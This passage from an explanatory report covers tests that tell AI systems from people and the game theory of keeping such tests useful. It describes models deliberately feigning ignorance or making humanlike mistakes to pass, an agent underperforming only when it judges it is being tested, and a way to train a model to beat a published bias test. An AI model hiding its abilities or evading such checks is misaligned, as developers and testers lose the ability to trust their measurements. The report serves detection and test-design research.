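Interrogators often made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. When interrogators explained their choices, they mostly mentioned style or the flow of the conversation. But those who cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. One judged a witness human for not knowing something that "any AI should know". Because ignorance was a fairly reliable sign of a person, a model that knows a great deal has to feign ignorance to pass. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, rather than by showing how much they knew.

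The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from mistakes. The persona changed the model's tone, vocabulary and apparent interests at once, so the 37-point gap for GPT-4.5 is the effect of the whole persona. To separate the causes, researchers would need to test a persona that used slang but answered every factual question correctly.

Interrogators still couldn't reliably tell the AI from a person in longer conversations. Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games, each 15 minutes long, with 205 new participants. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 also reached a pass rate of at least 50%.

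### Survey respondents that hide what they know

Researchers pay people small sums to take online surveys, which gives someone with a convincing program a reason to let it answer. The usual defence is an attention check, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, which catches people who aren't reading. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that passed 99.8% of these checks.

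His program also got past logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleth" questions. A reverse shibboleth asks for something that a language model can do easily and most people can't, such as reciting a long legal text from memory. A good answer reveals a machine, so the program had to hide what it could do in order to pass.

Reverse shibboleths catch respondents who do too well, unlike attention checks and logic puzzles, which catch those who do badly. A survey with both would catch a program that always did its best or always did badly, but Westwood's result shows that a program can tell which kind of question it faces and adjust its answers.

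Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that bad data is a substantial problem but argue that Westwood overstates the threat from AI and mixes up different risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found they had not yet done so. Natalia Pinzón, who studies survey data integrity at the University of California, Davis, and was not involved in the study, called it rigorous. She added that people who give fraudulent answers, sometimes with a language model's help, are a broader problem.

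Both groups of researchers include employees of Prolific, which recruits people for online studies and would lose business if customers thought its participants were machines. Still, Westwood built his program to demonstrate a danger, so its success shows that such a program is possible but is little evidence of how many people use one.

### Testing for a limited memory

In *Are they human?*, Schug and Lake (2026) tried to detect machines using tasks that machines do "too well to be human". They chose serial recall, in which participants see a list of items and repeat it in order. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, but a language model can reread the list.

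A machine could get around a simple limit on scores by leaving out a few items. Schug and Lake therefore fitted the answers with a model of human memory that accounts for which errors people make as well as how many. For example, people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best, and they often swap neighbouring items. A machine that dropped items at random could match the human score and still make a set of errors unlikely for a person. The method distinguished online participants from language models even when the researchers had told the models to imitate the limits of human memory.

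Turing foresaw this difficulty of choosing a suitable mistake, but it may not last. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), models told to imitate people also remembered more than people did, but better instructions and a component that compacts stored material made their forgetting more humanlike. That work was meant to simulate human users, so the memory test could become less reliable even if nobody tries to beat it.

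### Eleven questions about judgment

The cognitive-bias test by Dgani and colleagues gives a machine a similar reason to do worse. One question is how many two-member committees a group of ten people could form. The answer is 45, which a language model can work out immediately and many people would only guess. To pass, a machine might have to give a wrong number. Other questions have no right answer, such as whether a student would rather see universities cut teachers' salaries or raise fees. On those, a machine only has to choose what people prefer, so the test rewards matching human tastes as well as hiding ability.

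The classifier's average AUC of 0.993 comes from 13 rounds of testing, one for each AI system. The systems were 12 language models and a copy of the part of Westwood's program that answers questions. In each round, the researchers trained the classifier on answers from 12 of the systems and most of the people, then tested it on answers from the remaining system and the remaining people. The lowest AUC in any round was 0.982.

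The AUC for Westwood's program was 0.983, so imitating people made it only slightly harder to detect than the average model. Dgani and colleagues had even helped the program by removing "I don't know" as an option and collecting the answers again. At first, 84 of the 200 characters it played had given that answer at least once. Claiming not to know is one way to hide ability, but no person had done it here, so the answer would have exposed those characters immediately.

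Newer models weren't harder to detect. When the researchers trained the classifier on nine older models and tested it on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the AUC was 0.991. This suggests that general progress doesn't make models answer these questions as people do.

### What the high scores leave open

None of the 13 systems was trained to beat these questions. Twelve answered them without being told to seem human. Westwood designed the other to pass as a person, but only against the checks in ordinary surveys. The high AUCs therefore measure how well the test works before anyone adapts AI to beat it, and the incentive argument is about what happens after that.

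The paper includes all 11 questions, so anyone can read them. The answers are numbers or choices from a short list, which a machine can produce as easily as a person. Someone could collect people's answers and train a model to give similar ones. This kind of training worked well on the known features in the experiment by Rmus and colleagues, so the bias test would probably be much worse at detecting a system trained this way.

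The test needs few questions, which adds to the risk. With only the three most informative questions, the average AUC was practically unchanged, and the error rate at the researchers' chosen setting rose only from 1.3% to 1.9%. A short test is convenient for a survey, but it also gives an imitator fewer answers to get right.

Whether anyone would train a model to pass the test depends on how much money it could earn. Dgani and colleagues paid each participant £1.35. If training a model on human answers cost £5,000, its operator would need to complete about 3,700 surveys to recover that cost, before paying to run the model and maintain the accounts. That isn't worthwhile if only one survey uses the test. If hundreds of surveys adopted the same questions, one model could earn money from all of them, so wider use of the test would attract more attackers.

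Real people who take many surveys might also look up the hospital problem, or remember it from last time, and start giving the right answer. A classifier trained on the original 914 people could then misclassify these participants as machines.

### Making mistakes only when tested

A model trained to make mistakes would be worse at its real work, which is a strong reason to doubt that these tests will lead developers to build human weaknesses into general models. Customers use AI partly because it can add up long columns of figures and remember a whole document. A developer that removed those abilities would lose customers, few of whom would care whether the model could pass as human on a memory test.

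The objection is much weaker if a model can confine its mistakes to the test. Turing's machine gets sums wrong only because it is playing the game. GPT-4.5 could play an uninformed young person for five minutes and remain just as capable for every other user. Westwood's program used o4-mini, an ordinary OpenAI model that nobody had to make less capable for the purpose.

An agent that makes humanlike errors only when it thinks it is being tested can perform much better on real tasks than one that makes them all the time. If an agent makes such errors in 5% of everything it does, it spoils one real task in 20. If it makes them at the same rate but only when it thinks it is being tested, and it wrongly thinks so in 1% of real tasks, it spoils about one real task in 2,000. A toolmaker who can recognise tests reliably therefore has little reason to worry about lost performance.

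A program that takes surveys for money may lose nothing by making mistakes on purpose, because its operator is paid for finishing the survey, not for correct answers. Errors do more harm when the test is part of the job. If an online shop judged visitors by how often they forgot something while shopping, an agent could pass only by sometimes forgetting what its user had asked for. But the shop would have to observe real customers closely to know how often people forget.

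A machine that makes mistakes only when tested still has to make convincing ones. Agrawal argues in *Guilty until proven human* that this is difficult because reproducing human cognition is an unsolved scientific problem, whereas faking an iris scan is an engineering problem. He also points out that researchers, rather than fraudsters, built the neural networks that defeated text CAPTCHAs.

Schug and Lake told models to imitate human memory, and the models failed, which supports his argument for now. But an imitator only needs to reproduce the part of human cognition that a particular test measures. His point about CAPTCHAs also weakens his argument, because fraudsters could use what researchers build for other reasons. For example, researchers who want realistic simulated users are now working on humanlike forgetting.

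Developers have another reason not to train their models to hide their ability. Jones told UC San Diego that for the models, the Turing test is "a game about lying". A developer that taught a model to seem less able whenever it recognised a test could no longer trust its own tests of what the model can do.

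## Keeping a test useful: secrecy, variation, renewal and stakes

A tester can't count on finding a human trait that machines will never show, but can make copying a trait less worthwhile, for example by raising the pass mark, hiding the rule or changing the tasks. These measures also affect people who take the test honestly, and some are harder on them than on anyone running an AI.

### Raising the pass mark

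In the scoring game described earlier, AIs start with scores from 20 to 60 and people with scores from 60 to 100. Passing is worth 10 and each added point costs 0.5, so an operator gains by adding points if the AI needs less than 20 to pass. With a pass mark of 60, half of the 200 AIs pass. A mark of 80 stops all of them, because raising even the highest-scoring AI from 60 to 80 would cost as much as passing is worth. But half of the 800 people also start below 80, and they must now either pay to seem more human than they naturally do or fail.

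| Pass mark | AIs that pass | People who must pay or fail | Average cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 50 | 200 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 0 | 400 | 2.50 |

The last column averages over all 800 people, including those who pay nothing. Raising the mark from 70 to 80 keeps out as many AIs as raising it from 60 to 70, but it adds three times as much to people's costs, because more people have to buy points and they need more of them. The table also assumes that people value passing as much as the operators do. If passing is worth only 4 to each person, nobody will buy more than eight points, and the 240 people who start below 72 will fail.

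In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Milli, Miller and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. They define social burden as the average effort or expense that people who deserve to pass would need to pass, whether or not they choose to. They then consider the rule that would be most accurate if nobody gamed it. When people do game the test, any tester who gets better results than that rule would give must also impose a higher social burden. Gaming makes undeserving cases look better, so the tester can improve on the original rule only by raising the pass mark, which never makes passing easier for anyone.

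The proof assumes that looking more qualified takes more effort the further someone goes, and that looking less qualified takes none. It concerns stricter use of the same features, so a tester who finds a better criterion might still improve accuracy without burdening people. Milli and colleagues recommend weighing accuracy against the burden on people, and often choosing a threshold between the extremes. They also suggest raising the threshold gradually where people learn the rule over time, as self-published romance authors did when they used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

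### Who bears the cost

Suppose one group of people has scores spread evenly from 60 to 100, and another has scores spread evenly from 60 to 80. With a pass mark of 60, the average cost is zero in both groups. At 70, it is 0.63 in the first group and 1.25 in the second. At 80, it is 2.50 in the first and 5.00 in the second. Raising the pass mark widens the gap between the groups, even though everyone in both is human.

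Milli and colleagues prove that the gap widens in this way under fairly broad conditions, and illustrate it with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a higher threshold increased the difference in what the two groups would have to spend to qualify. The researchers used real scores but assumed the cost of raising them.

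They also describe an employer who treats grammatical mistakes in job applications as a sign of carelessness. Careful applicants who learned English later also make such mistakes, so the employer underrates them. The example is hypothetical, but AI detection can create a similar problem for scientists who use AI to polish their English, since detectors often flag abstracts that a model has only reworked.

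Autistic people may face a different risk. For *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025), Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues interviewed 16 people in the United States who build or study humanlike chatbots, robots and similar systems. One called text-only communication too robotic, and another thought giving advice in a monotone made a bot seem less human. The researchers point out that people often call autistic people robotic for similar reasons, including preferring writing to talking. Twelve of the 16 interviewees had not considered the accessibility needs of neurodivergent users, including autistic people.

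A test designer with the same idea of what is human could class autistic people as machines. The study gives a reason to expect this problem but doesn't show how common it is, because its participants were building products rather than detectors and it measured no error rates.

Disabled people can fail a test because they use a computer differently. Someone who navigates with a keyboard and a screen reader makes few of the cursor movements that a mouse test measures. A tester needs to measure the false positive rate for each group separately, because the overall rate can hide such failures. If a test wrongly rejects half of a group that makes up 5% of users, and 1% of everyone else, its overall rate is only about 3.5%.

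### When secrecy helps and when it backfires

Hiding the rule makes operators guess what score their AIs need. Suppose the pass mark is 60 but everyone believes it is 58. Operators whose AIs start between 38 and 58 raise their scores only to 58, so those AIs fail. AIs that start between 58 and 60 also fail, because their operators think they already pass. Every person passes without doing anything. Secrecy therefore keeps out the 100 AIs that would have passed an open test.

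The same two-point mistake does far more damage when the mark is stricter. Suppose the mark is 80 but everyone believes it is 78. People who start between 60 and 78 raise their scores to 78 and fail, and those who start between 78 and 80 do nothing and fail. The test rejects all 400 people who start below 80, even though only 40 of them start between the believed mark and the real one. Guessing too high does less damage. If everyone believes the mark is 82, only the 40 people who start below 62 give up, although many others raise their scores more than they need to.

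Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call this difference the "price of opacity". It is the tester's error rate when people respond to their guess about the rule, minus the tester's error rate when they know the rule. In the example, with 1,000 cases, the difference is 40 percentage points at a mark of 80 and −10 points at a mark of 60. It can be large even when people guess well, because those who adapt stop as soon as they think they have done enough. They end up near the pass mark, where a small mistake changes the result.

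The researchers prove that secrecy must hurt the tester if it changes more than twice as many verdicts as the open rule gets wrong. Each changed verdict either corrects an error or creates one. Secrecy can't correct more errors than the open rule makes, so beyond that point it must create more errors than it corrects.

Ghalme and colleagues also simulated a secret lending rule using 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. The simulated borrowers had to infer the rule from other people's results. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about nine percentage points when borrowers saw few results, and by about four when they saw 4,096. When borrowers saw few results, the lender refused roughly half of the creditworthy borrowers it would have accepted under an open rule. One borrower would have qualified without changing anything, but nearly all her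 contacts had been refused loans. She therefore misjudged the rule, changed her application and was refused. A student who gives up a natural writing style because of rumours about a detector could make the same mistake.

Secrecy therefore suits a test that ordinary people pass without changing their behaviour, but not a strict one. Even for the first kind of test, its benefit may not last. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) used card-fraud data to simulate subjects who pooled their results. A secret fixed rule did well at first but lost its advantage within 100 pooled results, even though 5% of them were wrong. A toolmaker with access to a public detector could collect that many quickly.

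A secret rule also gives people who are wrongly flagged little to contest. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). The university relied on Turnitin's detector. Its *Turnitin AI writing detection tool* (2023) told staff that they could see the detector's score but students could not. According to NDTV's *Australian university caught using AI to wrongly accuse students of cheating*, students had to prove their innocence, while the university's case rested on a single report from the detector.

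Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. That share isn't the detector's false positive rate, since some students whose cases the university dismissed may have used AI, and some it found guilty may not have. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025. A student accused of inventing a reference can produce it, but one accused because of a percentage can't show where the calculation went wrong without knowing how the software made it.

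### Publishing several possible rules

A tester can also publish several possible rules without revealing which one will apply. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) give the example of a company that says its coding interview will cover either problem-solving or the basics of algorithms. Applicants who are good at both don't need to prepare. Those who are good at only one would have to learn the other to be sure of passing, and some will find that too much work.

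In a simulation, accuracy rose from 88.4% with one published rule to 94.5% with two and 99.2% with three. Because the researchers built the data so that three rules could separate the groups, these figures show what is possible rather than typical. With other simulated data, the social burden fell at first as they added rules and then rose moderately, which suggests that a limited amount of uncertainty works best.

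The method assumes that subjects change their features only if the change guarantees success under every possible rule. An anxious job applicant might behave that way, but a spammer with thousands of accounts can tolerate most of them failing, so uncertainty should deter spammers less.

### Choosing at random

Random decisions can remove the reason to copy a trait. Suppose half of a website's visitors are people who show the trait and half are AIs that don't. An AI's operator gains 1 if the AI passes and loses 0.5 by making it copy the trait. If the site always admits visitors with the trait and rejects the rest, every operator copies it. The site can then do no better than admit everyone or no one, and either choice is right for half the visitors.

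Now suppose the site admits every visitor with the trait and a random half of those without it. Copying the trait raises an AI's chance of passing from 50% to 100%. That gain is worth 0.5, the same as the cost of copying, so operators have no reason to copy. The site is right about all the people and half of the AIs, or 75% of cases. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) uses this simple example to show that a random rule can beat every fixed one. The benefit shrinks as copying gets cheaper. At a cost of 0.1, the site would have to admit 90% of the AIs to discourage copying, and would be right in only 55% of cases.

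The site also has to keep using the random rule after operators stop copying the trait. At that point it could do better by refusing everyone without the trait, but operators who expect this will start copying again. Braverman and Garg prove that, in their model, every random rule that beats the best fixed rule has this weakness. They add that the law may require the same outcome for applicants with identical features, which a random rule can't guarantee.

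A site can check one of two traits at random and still reject every AI that shows neither. Suppose passing is worth $10 to an AI's operator and copying either trait costs $6. If the site always checks the same trait, copying it earns the operator $4. If the site picks one of the two at random for each visitor, copying one trait still costs $6 but gives only an even chance of passing, which is worth $5 on average. Copying both costs $12, so the operator loses money either way and gives up.

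This works only if each trait costs between 5 and 10 to copy. Below 5, copying both is profitable, and above 10, checking a single trait would be enough. The site could instead require both traits every time, but that would reject more people. If 90% of people show each trait and the traits are independent, requiring both would reject 19% of people rather than 10%.

Geary and Gouk found the same pattern in simulations with three real data sets. When the difficulty of gaming was at its most favourable level, choosing randomly between two rules improved accuracy by 8 to 15 percentage points over the best single rule. When gaming was very easy, both approaches did no better than chance. The random choice kept its advantage after subjects pooled their results, because earlier choices didn't reveal the next one. Using more than two rules added little.

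All these calculations assume that failing has consequences for the visitor. A visitor who can retry without consequences needs to copy only one trait and keep trying until the site checks for it.

A tester who picks rules at random sometimes does better by announcing each choice than by hiding it. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) shows this for a tester who is still learning which rule works while an adversary chooses the cases. Announcing the rule makes it easier to predict how subjects will respond.

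### New tasks and held-back features

New puzzles of a familiar kind stop people from reusing old answers, but not from building a machine that can solve that kind of puzzle. Changing the kind of task offers more protection. The models that Rmus and colleagues trained to match known features passed much less often on withheld features, and least often on other tasks. The researchers suggest continually generating and redesigning tasks automatically. They didn't try this, and testers would need data on how a wide range of people do each new task to know how many people it wrongly rejects.

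Messina's *Dual Turing Test* (2025) proposes a version for conversation. In each round, a judge compares a person's and a machine's replies to a new prompt, and both replies must reach a minimum quality. This would stop a machine from passing by answering badly, as some early contest programs did. Testers would then look for machine replies that escape detection and use them to retrain an automatic detector. Messina reports no experiments, and the quality requirement could also exclude people who write poorly.

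A tester could also use withheld features to detect whether anyone is gaming a test. Suppose the tester publishes five features and withholds five others. At launch, the published features have an AUC of 0.90 and the withheld ones 0.85. If a year later the published features have dropped to 0.60 but the withheld ones are still at 0.84, someone is probably copying the published features. If both have dropped to about 0.60, the likelier causes are general progress, broad imitation of people or a leak.

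The comparison is fair only if general progress affects both sets about equally. Better video software might reproduce blinking but not the pattern of blood flow in a face. This would look like gaming the test even if nobody had tried to pass it. The tester should therefore choose sets that, before publication, changed at similar rates across several generations of AI.

Calculating an AUC also requires cases whose source is known, and a website doesn't know which of its visitors are AIs. It could instead estimate how many AIs are among the visitors who pass on the published features. Suppose 90% of the people in this group would also pass on the held-back features, while 39% of the AIs would, as in the experiment by Rmus and colleagues. If 750 of 1,000 visitors in the group pass on the held-back features, about 294 of the 1,000 are AIs, since 90% of 706 plus 39% of 294 is about 750. The 39%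 would differ for another test, so the tester would have to estimate it by trying to game the test first.

The held-back features should be used only to monitor the test. If they also affected who passed, outsiders could gradually work them out from the results, and people would again face a rule they couldn't contest.

A planned retirement date limits how much anyone can earn by copying a trait. Suppose a toolmaker spends $10,000 to copy a trait and earns $1,000 a month from it. The toolmaker breaks even after ten months, but loses $4,000 if the test ends after six. Retiring a test does little good if the same tool also beats the replacement, so the next test has to measure something different. The monitoring described above can show when to retire a test early.

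Frequent changes to a test can also cause honest people to fail because they are still following an old rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the rule can multiply the guaranteed limit on the tester's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the past, so the limit can be ten times as high when γ is 0.9. If people have to adapt to a new version, the tester should tell them what has changed.

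### What depends on the result

The same test can work well at low stakes and fail at high stakes. In the scoring game with a pass mark of 60, a reward of 2 makes it worthwhile for an AI to raise its score by up to four points, so 20 of the 200 AIs pass. That number rises to 100 with a reward of 10 and to all 200 with a reward of 20. The share of people among those who pass falls from 97.6% to 88.9% and then to 80%. Similarly, in simulations by Geary and Gouk, accuracy fell to chance when the test was easy to game relative to the reward. Both results come from models, not from real tests that offered different rewards.

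Research estimates have two advantages over decisions about individuals. Writers usually gain nothing by changing a total, and researchers can correct a total for known errors. If a test has a true positive rate *t* and a false positive rate *f*, and flags a share *p* of all texts, the estimated share written by AI is

(*p* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

The teacher's imaginary test in the first section, with rates of 75% and 25%, flagged 300 of 1,000 essays. The formula gives (0.30 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25), or 10%, which is the correct share. With this many essays, chance would typically move the estimate by about three percentage points.

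The correction fails if people start gaming the test and the researchers don't notice. If humanizers cut the true positive rate to 50%, the test flags 275 essays and the formula gives 5%, half the correct figure. A university that began using the same detector to punish students could therefore make its own statistics inaccurate.

Treating a flag only as a reason to look further lowers the stakes of the test, but only if staff follow that policy. Gregor Kennedy, a deputy vice-chancellor at the University of Melbourne, told the student magazine Farrago that a report from Turnitin's detector "alone is not a sufficient basis for an allegation of misconduct". The magazine's interviews with students, tutors and student advocates suggest that the distinction between a flag and evidence is often unclear in practice. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) lists withheld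 grades, failed subjects and emotional harm among the effects that falsely accused students reported.

### Design rules

- Set the pass mark so that ordinary people pass without changing their behaviour, and measure false positives separately for non-native speakers, autistic people and disabled people. Milli and colleagues show that a stricter mark raises costs for people who deserve to pass and can widen gaps between groups.
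- Explain the rule to anyone it can harm, and let them see and challenge the result. The loan simulations by Ghalme and colleagues and the Australian Catholic University case show what secrecy can cost.
- Hold back some features, but use them only to check for gaming. The models trained by Rmus and colleagues did much worse on withheld features, while Geary and Gouk found that a secret rule used for decisions soon lost its advantage.
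- Choose at random between two accurate rules that rely on different traits if copying is moderately expensive, and limit retries. Geary and Gouk found no benefit when copying was very cheap.
- Set a retirement date before launch and replace the test with a different kind of task. Training on one task helped the models of Rmus and colleagues little on others, though nobody in that study tested a schedule of replacements.
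- Use human-trait tests for estimates, or as a reason to look further, rather than as the only barrier to something valuable. The scoring game and the simulations by Geary and Gouk both predict failure when the reward far exceeds the cost of copying. For such cases, a personhood credential may be a better choice.
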